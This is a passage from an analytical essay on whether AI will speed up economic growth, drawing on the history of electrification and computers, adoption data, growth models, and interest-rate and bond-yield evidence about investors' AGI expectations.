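David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, argue that factories were slow to electrify mainly because older plants still worked well enough that replacing them was unprofitable. Electricity from regional utilities also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914. Firms invested heavily in new plants in the 1920s, and electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.

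Productivity growth sped up at the same time. TFP in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, with faster growth in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. Electricity was one cause, and higher wages were another. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to use workers more efficiently.

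Other sectors improved much less than manufacturing, so TFP in the private economy as a whole rose by only about 22% over the decade, or 2% a year. A technology that raised productivity as much as electrification did in its best decade would leave growth well below 10% a year.

The main cause of the delay applies only partly to AI. Offices have no shafts or belts to write off, and firms can add AI to computers they already own, but they still have to redesign the work. A firm that asks AI to draft the same documents for the same chain of approvals is doing much the same as the factory owner who put an electric motor on the old shafts.

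### Computers and the productivity J-curve

Computers were also slow to raise productivity. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American private business grew by about 1.5% a year from 1990 to 1995 and about 2.5% a year from 1995 to 1998. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, attribute about two-thirds of this one-point increase to making and using computers and related technology. If AI added the same amount, growth of 2% would rise to about 2.7%.

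The early gains may be partly hidden. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that a major new technology needs a great deal of investment in training, software and new ways of working, most of which statisticians don't count as output. Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units, and their firm moves five of them to redesigning how it works. Output falls to 95 units and measured productivity falls by 5%, although the five are making something valuable. When the redesign is finished, the five return to production and the 100 workers make 110 units. Measured productivity then rises by about 16%, but the true gain since the start is 10%. On a chart, the fall and rise look like the letter J.

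With this correction for computer hardware and software, the paper puts American TFP at the end of 2017 about 16% above the official level. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* makes the related argument that investing in learning and waiting for supporting inventions are normal parts of adopting a new general-purpose technology.

The J-curve could easily conceal a modest early benefit from AI, but not explosive growth. Unmeasured investment lowers measured growth only while its share of output is rising. To hide half a percentage point of growth a year for four years, that share would have to rise by a total of 2 percentage points. To make 10% growth look like 2%, it would have to rise by about 8 percentage points every year. Spending on data centres is not hidden, because GDP already counts it as investment.

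### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, and they expect large effects over decades. They distinguish three stages: inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and adoption. Narayanan's slides of the same title split adoption into early use and later adaptation. A large language model is an invention, a code editor built on it is a product, and people making simple apps with the editor are early adopters. Adaptation comes when people and organisations change what they do. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so much faster invention need not produce much faster adoption.

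Safety is one limit on how fast AI spreads. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a tool that the software company Epic built to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after suspecting an infection. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because testing on real roads could expand only after each round proved safe.

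Organisations also limit how fast AI spreads. Much of what a firm knows is not written down, and privacy rules may stop it from sharing the rest, so each industry and sometimes each firm has to learn separately how to use AI. The essay also warns against treating access to AI as use of it. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Personal computers had reached only 20% of adults three years after their first mass-market release. But a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and its owner may have used it for many more hours, so AI may not be spreading faster.

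Narayanan and Kapoor sharpened their position in a May 2025 post, "AGI is not a milestone", whose subtitle denies that any capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, adds that effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly and even if AI starts to improve itself, because many of the obstacles lie outside the AI system. When people from the AI 2027 project ask Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2027, the two answer that it will look much like it did in 2025. They also say that if they are wrong, their view will probably be wrong as a whole.

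Their argument explains well why a better model doesn't immediately produce a richer economy. It is weaker as a forecast, because they give no probabilities and base the timescale of "decades" mainly on technologies that people had to fit into the economy themselves. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?* reads Narayanan's comments as describing gradual progress over the next few decades to systems that can replace people in much of what they do. If that is right, he and the AI companies disagree largely about when such systems will arrive.

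### How far AI has spread

The share of American firms that use AI rose steadily from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026 on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. If it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50% in early 2031. If it instead followed an S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle, it would reach 50% in late 2029. Electric motors took about twenty years to go from 5% to 50% of factory power. But that figure measures the share of factory power that motors supplied, whereas a firm counts as an AI user even if AI does very little of its work.

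Profits from AI have not kept pace with its use. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) finds that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%. Such surveys rely on companies' own impressions, and the 37% would not change if companies already benefiting began to benefit much more. Competition could also pass the gains on to customers. Still, if AI were already transforming most firms, this share should have risen.

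AI has spread furthest in software, and there too the gains shrink before they reach customers. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, check it and persuade someone to use it, though better AI might later take over these bottleneck tasks. Downloads are harder to raise, because users have limited time for new software.

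National productivity statistics show no clear effect from AI yet. Labour productivity has grown faster since 2022, but Luck attributes this mainly to firms shedding surplus workers, and total factor productivity barely grew in the year to early 2026.

A rough calculation suggests that we shouldn't expect to see much. The Anthropic Institute's paper estimates that people used AI for about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026. The MIT Stone Center sets out a simple version of the paper's formula, which multiplies the share of work done with AI by the cost saving and by labour's share of income. With the saving from the modest scenario, TFP is higher by

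0.014 × 0.30 × 0.60 ≈ 0.25%.

That is about 0.07 points a year over the three and a half years since ChatGPT launched, the same annual rate Acemoglu forecasts for the decade. It is far too small to detect in the national figures, so flat TFP is consistent with AI never mattering much, but also with AI having hardly begun to spread.

### When potential output doubles every year

Past lags might matter much less if AGI made the possible gains enormous. Cunningham tests this by separating actual output from potential output, which is what the economy could produce if it made full use of AGI. He assumes actual output closes half of any gap between them in 20 years, or 3.4% of it each year, and calls this a very conservative reading of the historical record. In his model, potential output doubles every year because the number of AGIs does.

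After five years, potential output is 32 times its starting level. Even if firms had made no use of AGI until then, closing 3.4% of the gap between actual and potential output in the next year would add 0.034 × 31 = 1.05 times the original output, so the economy would double that year despite very slow adoption.

The result depends on measuring the gap in absolute terms, and the growth record of poor countries casts doubt on that approach. A country with a tenth of the frontier's income could in principle produce ten times as much by copying richer ones. Under Cunningham's rule, it would grow by 0.034 × 9, or 31%, a year. No economy has sustained growth close to that rate. Hong Kong, Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, the usual examples of miraculous growth, grew about 6% a year per person from 1960 to 1995, according to Comin and Hobijn.

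A rule that fits these countries better is that an economy closes 3.4% of its gap in log income with the frontier each year. Its growth rate then depends on how many doublings behind it is. A country with a tenth of the frontier's income would grow about 8% a year. The 3.4% rate looks reasonable, since Comin, Hobijn and Rovito's *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* found that countries' use of a given technology converged by an average of 4% a year, and three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

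The table applies both rules to potential output that doubles every year. It starts with no gap and leaves out ordinary growth.

| Year | Potential output, compared with the start | Growth that year, absolute gap | Growth that year, logarithmic gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 4 times | 10% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 8 times | 21% | 7.1% |
| 5 | 32 times | 55% | 12% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 98% | 23% |

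The logarithmic rule removes most of the explosive growth in the first few years, but growth still passes 10% in the fifth year. Slow adoption of this kind can't keep growth near 2% for long if potential output doubles every year.

That condition requires AGI that can do every kind of work, and enough power, factories and materials for each new generation of AGIs. If potential output grew by 10% a year instead, even Cunningham's more generous rule would give growth of only 4% in the tenth year. Someone who expects AI to be limited to office work can therefore still argue that slow adoption will limit growth.

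Both rules also assume that adoption begins at once and that a larger gap always brings faster growth. The history of electric motors looks more like a fixed delay, since manufacturing productivity rose little for decades and then surged. If firms had to reorganise for 15 years before they gained anything from AGI, growth would stay ordinary during that time however large the gap became. Such a long wait is harder to believe when the possible gain is 32-fold. Factory owners kept their old shafts because replacing them hardly paid, but they would have replaced them quickly if a rival could produce many times as much at the same cost.

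### Whether AGI could speed its own adoption

Much of the work of adopting a technology is ordinary skilled labour, such as studying how a firm operates, rewriting its software, testing the new system and training the staff. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that OpenAI already sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their work. Unlike electric motors, which couldn't help redesign the factories that adopted them, AGI could by definition do these engineers' jobs, and a firm could have as many AI engineers as it could pay for.

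Firms would also need less redesign to use AGI than to use earlier technologies. A system that can do everything a remote employee does could use the same email, documents and meetings, so a firm could start with its existing organisation and improve it later. Entrepreneurs could also build new companies around AGI, much as the new plants of the 1920s let manufacturers use unit drive. If this shortened the half-life of the gap from 20 years to five, growth in the third year of the table would be 27% instead of 7%, even on the logarithmic rule.

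Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technology doesn't remove obstacles that have little to do with technology. Their guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on equipment from the middle of the 20th century even though the harm from the delay is obvious. Greater intelligence doesn't give a system the legal authority to approve its own use, and it can't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. Firms may also want to watch AGI work for a while before trusting it with important decisions, even if it does well on tests.

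These obstacles differ between industries. Hospitals, airlines and courts could take years to adopt AGI, while advertising, software and much office work have few legal barriers and little equipment to replace. Fast adoption in these less restricted industries would not be enough for 10% growth if their products soon became so cheap that they made up a small share of GDP. Housing, energy, transport and health care would also have to grow faster, and permits, construction and trials would still delay AGI's effects there.

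## What interest rates and asset prices imply

Slow adoption can delay fast growth, but people who expect the growth will prepare for it early. Someone sure of being ten times as rich in 15 years has little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. If enough people expect this, savings become scarce and interest rates rise long before the boom. Long-term interest rates therefore partly reflect the growth investors expect.

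The relevant rate is the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation. Economists usually measure it by the yields on government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, called Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) in the US. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until it matures, so yields rise when bond prices fall.

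### The interest-rate equation

The standard formula is

r = ρ + θg.

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The term ρ measures impatience, or how much less people value something for each year they wait for it, and θ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, θ is 1, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich.

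Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) explain in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that a risk of human extinction raises interest rates in the same way as extra impatience. If everyone has a chance δ of dying each year, the formula becomes approximately r = ρ + θg + δ. In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues imagine a 50% chance that humanity dies out next year. Borrowers would then have only a 50% chance of having to repay, so they would want to borrow at any rate below 100%.

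When growth is uncertain, the value of a future dollar has to be averaged over the possible outcomes. With logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.99, the one-year rate satisfies

1/(1 + r) = 0.99 × average of 1/(1 + g).

If growth is certain to be 2%, then 1 + r = 1.02/0.99, and the interest rate is about 3.0%. If there is instead a 10% chance of 30% growth and a 90% chance of 2%, the average of 1/(1 + growth) is 0.9/1.02 + 0.1/1.30 = 0.959, and the rate rises to about 5.3%.

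Expected growth in that case is 4.8%, and if people were certain of 4.8% growth, the interest rate would be 5.9%. The actual rise is smaller because a dollar matters less to people in the boom than in the ordinary year, so the ordinary outcome gets more weight than its 90% probability.

This effect becomes much stronger over long periods. Suppose the boom with a 10% chance of happening would last 30 years. People would end up more than 2,600 times as rich, so a dollar paid then would be worth almost nothing to them. The price of a 30-year bond would depend almost entirely on the 90% chance of no boom, and would fall by about a tenth. Spread over 30 years, that fall raises the yield by less than 0.4 percentage points. In general, if p is the chance of a boom or a catastrophe before a bond matures in T years, its yield rises by at most about −ln(1 − p)/T.

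### What investors seemed to expect

Chow and colleagues put forecasts of transformative AI, which they compare with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, into a version of this model. If the AI is safe, growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. They give a 15% chance that it instead kills everyone. This probability hardly affects the result, because either outcome makes people save less. The table shows how much each forecast, made at the start of 2023, should have raised the 30-year real interest rate.

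| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | About 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The US 30-year real interest rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and no real rate in Chow and colleagues' data had exceeded 5%. They concluded that investors were decisively rejecting the idea that transformative AI would arrive within ten years, and did not seem to consider it highly likely even within 30 to 50 years.

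The conclusion about ten years is much stronger than the other, because a rise of 6.5 points would have been impossible to miss. Even a 15% chance of a boom at some time in the next 30 years would raise the 30-year yield by at most 0.54 points. A rise that small could have been missed, since the 30-year rate had climbed by 2 points during 2022 alone, which Chow and colleagues attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Their model also predicts a rate of 2.8% with no chance of transformative AI, well above the actual 1.6%. We would need to know the ordinary rate far more precisely than that to detect a small chance of a boom.

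The theory has some support in the data. Chow and colleagues tested it using professional forecasts of growth and inflation in 89 countries, and inflation-linked bonds where they existed. When forecasters raised their estimate of ten-year growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1. But growth forecasts explained no more than a tenth of the changes in real rates. To reduce noise, the economists also dropped cases where expected growth changed by more than half a point between surveys, so the evidence comes mostly from revisions far smaller than a jump to 30% growth.

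Earlier studies found a weak or even negative link between growth and real rates, but most of them used shorter-term rates or cruder measures of expected inflation. Chow and colleagues make a good case against the cruder measures, which extrapolate past inflation and can be badly wrong when inflation is changing quickly.

Yields also reflect expectations about growth, not about AGI. Using the half-point estimate, an investor who expected AGI by 2030 but agreed with Moll and Imas's baseline of 4% to 5% growth would expect real rates to rise by only about 1.3 points. If the same investor expected ordinary growth, they would expect rates to hardly change.

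### The debate in 2026

Halperin still thinks investors do not expect growth to speed up soon. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, he discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates. Sumner, an economist who wrote about the interview, quotes him as saying that a rapid economic speed-up is quite possible, but that markets are not pricing one in for the next five, ten or perhaps even 20 years.

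Klein, who writes the newsletter The Overshoot, points out that real rates rose during the smaller productivity boom of the 1990s, starting from a meaningfully higher level than recent yields. That fits Halperin's reading, although ageing populations and other slow changes have also affected rates since then.

Federal Reserve policymakers disagree about how AI will affect interest rates, according to Christensen and Rudebusch (2026). Governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise them, partly because households that expect higher wages will save less and partly because companies will borrow to invest. Heavy spending on data centres could push rates up even if no one expects to be rich and the investment later disappoints, so a rise in yields would not by itself show that investors expected explosive growth.

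Another difficulty is that growth can change what people can buy. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can mean different things. If AI only made existing goods cheaper, an extra dollar would soon matter little. But if it produced an expensive treatment that added decades of healthy life, people might save as much as they could to afford it. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could keep money valuable, in which case real rates would not rise before a boom.

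### Bond yields around AI model releases

If investors think AI will cause fast growth, a surprisingly good new model should raise yields. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tested this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* and found the opposite. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

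They measured how yields on ordinary US government bonds and TIPS changed from six weeks before each release to six weeks after it. Average yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The fall began before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models, and yields were still lower six weeks afterwards.

This result could be due to chance, since there were only 30 dates and plenty of other economic news. To check, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found that a result as extreme as theirs would occur by chance about 4% of the time using 15 trading days on each side of a release, and 13% of the time using 30.

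The pattern is clearer when the economists separate the 17 releases for which the median AGI date on Metaculus moved earlier from the 13 for which it moved later. Yields fell significantly only around the first group, where the equivalent probabilities were 0.7% and 4%. The falls remained when the economists left out any single date, or controlled for surprises in economic data and swings in the stock market, but dropping certain combinations of two or three dates made them statistically insignificant.

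Taken literally, the interest-rate equation implies that good news about AI made investors expect slower growth, or a smaller chance of extinction or unlimited abundance. Under simplifying assumptions, the average release would have lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the total reduction would be 1.47 points, most of the ordinary 2% growth rate. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large and look for other explanations.

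If the gains from AI go mainly to shareholders, everyone else might expect lower wages and buy more safe bonds, which would push yields down even as the economy grew faster. In the main version of economist Caleb Maresca's model of this scenario, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Sumner doubts such models because he finds their assumptions about income distribution implausible. An earlier model by Maresca (2025) gave the opposite result, with households competing for wealth before AI arrives and pushing interest rates up.

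Some indirect evidence favours the unequal-gains explanation. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) compares closed models, which companies keep to themselves, with "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. Andrews and Farboodi report that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open-weight ones. We would expect this if investors thought open models would spread the gains more widely, but the sample is small and other explanations would fit too.

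Rich investors might also save most of their gains from AI and put some of the money into bonds. Andrews and Farboodi take this idea from Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026). In his model, though, optimism first raises the real interest rate because companies need money to build, and the rate is lower only once the economy has accumulated much more capital. The idea would therefore explain an immediate fall in long-term yields only if investors were looking past the building phase.

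A third explanation is that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) suggest this in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, where they question whether falling yields count against AI optimism. If they are right, the cost of insuring against a US default should also have fallen around good releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern of that kind, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

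Under all three explanations, yields can fall even when investors expect faster growth, which weakens the argument that low yields show investors expect no boom. But the explanations don't show that investors do expect one, and a tenth of a point is very small compared with the rises in Chow and colleagues' table. AI news seems to affect how investors value long-term bonds, but the bond data alone aren't enough to determine why.

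### Why AI shares can be expensive without a boom

High share prices for AI companies can be consistent with low bond yields. Suppose investors expect AI to add $1 trillion to the annual profits of a few companies, and value those profits at 25 times earnings. The shares would then be worth an extra $25 trillion. But $1 trillion is about 3% of US GDP, so even if all of it were new output, it would add only about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth over ten years.

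Fast growth could even leave share prices unchanged. If we ignore risk and assume that dividends grow with the economy, the price of a share is its dividend divided by r − g. Substituting r = ρ + θg gives

price = dividend / (ρ + (θ − 1)g).

When θ is 1, growth drops out of the formula. Faster growth increases future dividends, but investors discount them at a higher rate, and the two effects cancel. Faster growth lowers share prices when θ is above 1 and raises them when θ is below 1. Economists disagree about which case is realistic.

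Chow and colleagues add that shares would be worthless if humanity went extinct, that a government might seize the profits from transformative AI, and that the company that builds it might not be publicly traded. For all these reasons, they consider share prices a poor guide to AGI timelines. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved consistently around the releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied.

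Investment may be more informative, because companies are spending their own money. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, argue that the five largest US technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their spending. Their model can explain that spending only with a boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. Andrews and Farboodi read the paper as evidence of high expectations for GDP growth, with a lot of uncertainty. However, the executives who approve data centres may disagree with the investors who set bond prices.

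### Whether investors could be wrong

Chow and colleagues argue that if bond traders haven't understood AI, as believers in short timelines can claim, anyone who knows better could make a great deal of money. If the 20-year real yield rose from 1.6% to 4.6%, a bond paying a single sum in 20 years would lose about 44% of its value, and someone who had bet against it would collect the difference. Chow and colleagues estimate that such a rise would be worth about $1 trillion in the market for US government debt alone. At least one AI safety researcher, Paul Christiano, has written about betting against 30-year government bonds.

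Markets sometimes seem to work out hidden facts. After the Challenger shuttle exploded in 1986, investors seem to have identified the responsible company before any official finding. In 1954, shares of lithium producers soared after hydrogen bomb tests, although the use of lithium was secret. But in both cases somebody already knew the answer, or the evidence for it existed. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so these examples give only weak support for trusting the market's forecast.

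Traders may also have horizons too short to correct a mistake about the 2030s. A fund that bets on higher yields can lose money for years, and its clients may leave before the bet pays off. Chow and colleagues reply that the fund doesn't have to wait for AGI, because it profits as soon as other investors change their minds, but this helps only if they do so before its clients leave. Yields also move for many other reasons, so a fund could lose money despite being right about AI, or profit despite being wrong. Anyone who bet on higher yields at the start of 2022 made a profit, whether or not they were right about AI.

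The objection is strongest for human extinction, since nobody would be alive to spend the profits. The same reply applies: yields could rise beforehand, as the danger became obvious. For people who expect no warning, Chow and colleagues suggest borrowing cheaply now and spending the money, for instance on AI safety. This works in principle, but few people can borrow large sums for 30 years at the government's interest rate, so fears of a sudden extinction would have little effect on that rate.

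Good evidence shows that people save less when they expect to die sooner. In Malawi, savings and spending on education rose after a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives. But Chow and colleagues found almost no research on how a danger to everyone affects interest rates. Low yields therefore suggest that investors did not expect an imminent, widely shared boom, but they are weaker evidence that investors saw little risk of catastrophe.

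## Ways of combining the two expectations

A forecaster who takes both the growth record and the AI trends seriously can assign a probability to the growth rate each suggests and take the weighted average. Suppose the forecaster sees a 15% chance of 15% annual growth over the next decade and an 85% chance that growth stays at 2%. The median is 2%, in line with official forecasts, but the mean is 3.95%. The forecaster thinks fast growth is unlikely but still has good reason to prepare for it.

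### What the average means

Growth compounds, so averaging growth rates gives a different answer from averaging the resulting output. The table averages output, using the same two cases and weights.

| Years | Output at 2% growth | Output at 15% growth | Average output | Steady growth rate that gives this average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 times today's | 4.0 times | 1.6 times | 5.1% |
| 20 | 1.5 times | 16 times | 3.7 times | 6.8% |
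| 30 | 1.8 times | 66 times | 11.5 times | 8.5% |

After 30 years, the fast case accounts for 87% of average output, although it has only a 15% chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to how rich people will probably be, since there is an 85% chance that output will not have doubled by then. If every doubling of income is worth the same to people, we should average the logarithm of output instead, which gives growth of about 3.9% a year over any period.

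Unlikely forecasts can dominate the mean for the same reason. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between the lowest and highest published forecasts at nearly $1 quadrillion by 2035, which is about right for US output summed over ten years. Giving the highest forecast a 5% chance would add about $50 trillion to the mean. Lowering that chance to 3% would change the mean more than adding a percentage point of growth to the ordinary case.

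### When averaging resolves the conflict

Averaging the two expectations resolves the conflict if the weights satisfy the consistency rule. If a forecaster gives fast growth a 50% chance after AGI, a 15% weight on the boom is consistent with a 30% chance of AGI, but a 60% chance of AGI requires a weight of at least 30%. The median growth forecast is 2% in both cases, so reporting only the median can hide a contradiction, even from the forecaster.

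Readers can combine scenarios only if they know how likely each one is. Thornhill, in *Who's right about AI*, describes a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas whose central forecast has AI raising growth in US GDP per person to 2.1% a year for ten years. The paper also charts a scenario in which humanity dies out and GDP falls to zero.

A mean of 4% is also easy to mistake for a forecast of 4%. Moll and Imas consider growth of 4% to 5% a reasonable baseline for an economy with very capable AI. The forecaster in the example thinks growth will be either 2% or 15%, and gives 4% no chance. The two positions have similar means today, but a few years of growth data should distinguish them.

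Nobody has a tested method for choosing the weights. Narayanan and Kapoor make this complaint about estimates of human extinction in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a probability isn't authoritative in itself and may be only a guess, but they don't extend the complaint to forecasting in general. Growth forecasts have a better basis than extinction forecasts because GDP has a long record, but that record contains no economy with AGI.

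Plans that work in both cases depend less on how much weight each case gets. Zvi applies this to preparing for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

### Different forecasts for different dates

People can also expect little change soon and a great deal later. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, from a blog that usually argues that AI's near-term impact is overestimated, calls massive change in the next few years unrealistic. But it considers it plausible that AI will become more adaptable than people within decades and transform the world fairly soon afterwards. Moll and Imas also limit their claim to the next 10 to 15 years and decline to argue about 2080 or 2100.

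A forecaster can expect ordinary growth over the next decade and also expect a break from it within many people's lifetimes, because small chances add up over time. If each decade that begins with ordinary growth has a 15% chance of a break, the chance of a break is 39% within 30 years and passes 50% after about 43 years.

In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, forecasts AI's abilities separately from their use. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which leaves out physical work. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates the delay before AI does half of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that the delay is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread through most jobs, and he thinks AI has spread faster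 so far.

We can combine these estimates if we treat them as independent and read each date as the end of the year. The probability of AGI by 2027 and a delay of under ten years is 0.25 × 0.5 = 12.5%. AGI between 2028 and 2034 and a delay of under three years add 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. The chance that AI does half of knowledge-work jobs by the end of 2037 is therefore at least about 19%, and a similar calculation gives an upper bound of about 27%. So a person whose median date for AGI is 2034 can still think people will probably be doing most knowledge work in 2037.

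### Starting beliefs

An August 2026 essay in Asterisk tries to explain why debate hardly changes people's probabilities. Its author calls himself a sceptic and says he took part in the magazine's 2023 dialogue on explosive growth. He is almost certainly Matt Clancy, who says in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?* that he was the sceptic in that dialogue.

The essay argues that people stay close to their starting beliefs because the arguments on both sides are weak, and weak evidence shouldn't move anyone far. Growth models, for example, produce explosive growth under some assumptions and business as usual under others. The starting beliefs come from a lifetime of experience, almost none of it directly about AI. Clancy concedes that this explanation is partly circular, since we could define a weak argument as one that fails to change minds.

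Two people who correctly apply Bayes' rule to the same evidence can disagree even more afterward. Suppose some evidence is three times as likely if growth is about to break from its trend as if it isn't. That evidence triples the odds of a break, so a person who started at 5% moves to 14%, and a person who started at 30% moves to 56%. The gap between them grows from 25 percentage points to 43. The first person would need evidence 19 times as likely under a break to reach 50%, and the same evidence would move the second to 89%.

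The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasts of world growth above 15% in some year before 2100 only partly support this explanation. If the superforecasters and the AI experts had found the arguments equally strong, their odds should have changed by the same factor during the debate. But the superforecasters' median fell from 5% to 2.5%, roughly halving their odds, while the AI experts' median stayed at 25%. Halving the experts' odds would have lowered their median to about 14%. The groups therefore seem to have disagreed about the arguments as well, though medians from groups of 80 to 90 people are noisy.

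In Asterisk's 2023 debate, Clancy accepted that past accelerations in growth give some chance of another, but he gave them limited weight because people don't usually attribute them to a sudden influx of intelligence. A starting belief can contain many such judgements about whether past cases resemble AGI. It can also lead people to count evidence twice. For example, someone whose starting estimate of 5% already reflects 150 years of steady growth shouldn't lower it again when an opponent mentions that record.

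In *The Three AI Pills*, Zvi instead argues that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about what future AI will be able to do. He thinks most economists accept, at most, what AI can do today and assume its current flaws will remain. The survey Cunningham cites is evidence that this explanation is incomplete, because the experts surveyed expected only modestly faster growth even with rapid AI progress. Zvi's argument probably explains much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive, but less of the disagreement about what happens afterward.

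### The dispute over the outside view

Many starting beliefs in this debate come from an outside view. The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed the sequence of growth modes, relies on it heavily. According to *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a podcast with Erdil and Besiroglu, he often extrapolates the share of the economy that AI has automated, which suggests that full automation is centuries away.

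This method gives very different answers depending on which trend is extended. The Anthropic Institute estimates that people used AI for 1.4% of all work about three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. The share would reach 100% in roughly 250 years if it kept rising by 0.4 percentage points a year, but in a little over six years if it doubled every year. Both calculations extend a trend without considering causes, so a preference for the outside view gives no reason to choose one over the other. Erdil and Besiroglu reject Hanson's conclusion and prefer to ask how many core abilities AI still lacks and how many it has gained in the past 10 to 15 years.

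Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, objected in 2010 that people use the phrase "outside view" to end arguments. One person names a reference class and considers the matter settled, and if the other prefers a different class, neither has anything left to say. Yudkowsky accepts that the outside view works when a new case closely resembles many old ones, as when students predict when they will finish an essay, but he doesn't trust it for something as unfamiliar as AGI. His position is risky because almost anyone can find a reason why their own case is special.

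In 2021 Kokotajlo proposed that people stop using the term "outside view" and instead name the method they are using. By then people were applying the term to reference classes, trend extrapolation, analogies, deference to experts and a general suspicion of strange conclusions. The research that made the outside view respectable is mostly about how often something happened in similar cases, and it lends little support to the other uses. Kokotajlo's proposal seems a good rule here, because official growth forecasts, Roodman's curve and METR's extrapolations could all count as outside views, and they lead to different conclusions.

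Once people name the method, they can also check how well it has worked. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander collects cases in which forecasters expected a trend to flatten too early. United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters made the same mistake about solar power. In early 2026 a team from Wharton predicted a slowdown in METR's time horizons, and the next model exceeded their forecast. Alexander chose these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so the cases don't show how often such forecasts fail. He also mentions the airspeed record, which did flatten, at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. The 2% trend in US income has also lasted longer than some forecasters expected, including those whose hyperbolic curves would have reached infinity by now.

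### Why growth of 2% cannot last

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, questions whether 2% growth is a natural starting point. In *This Can't Go On* (2021), he calculates that if the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would become about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

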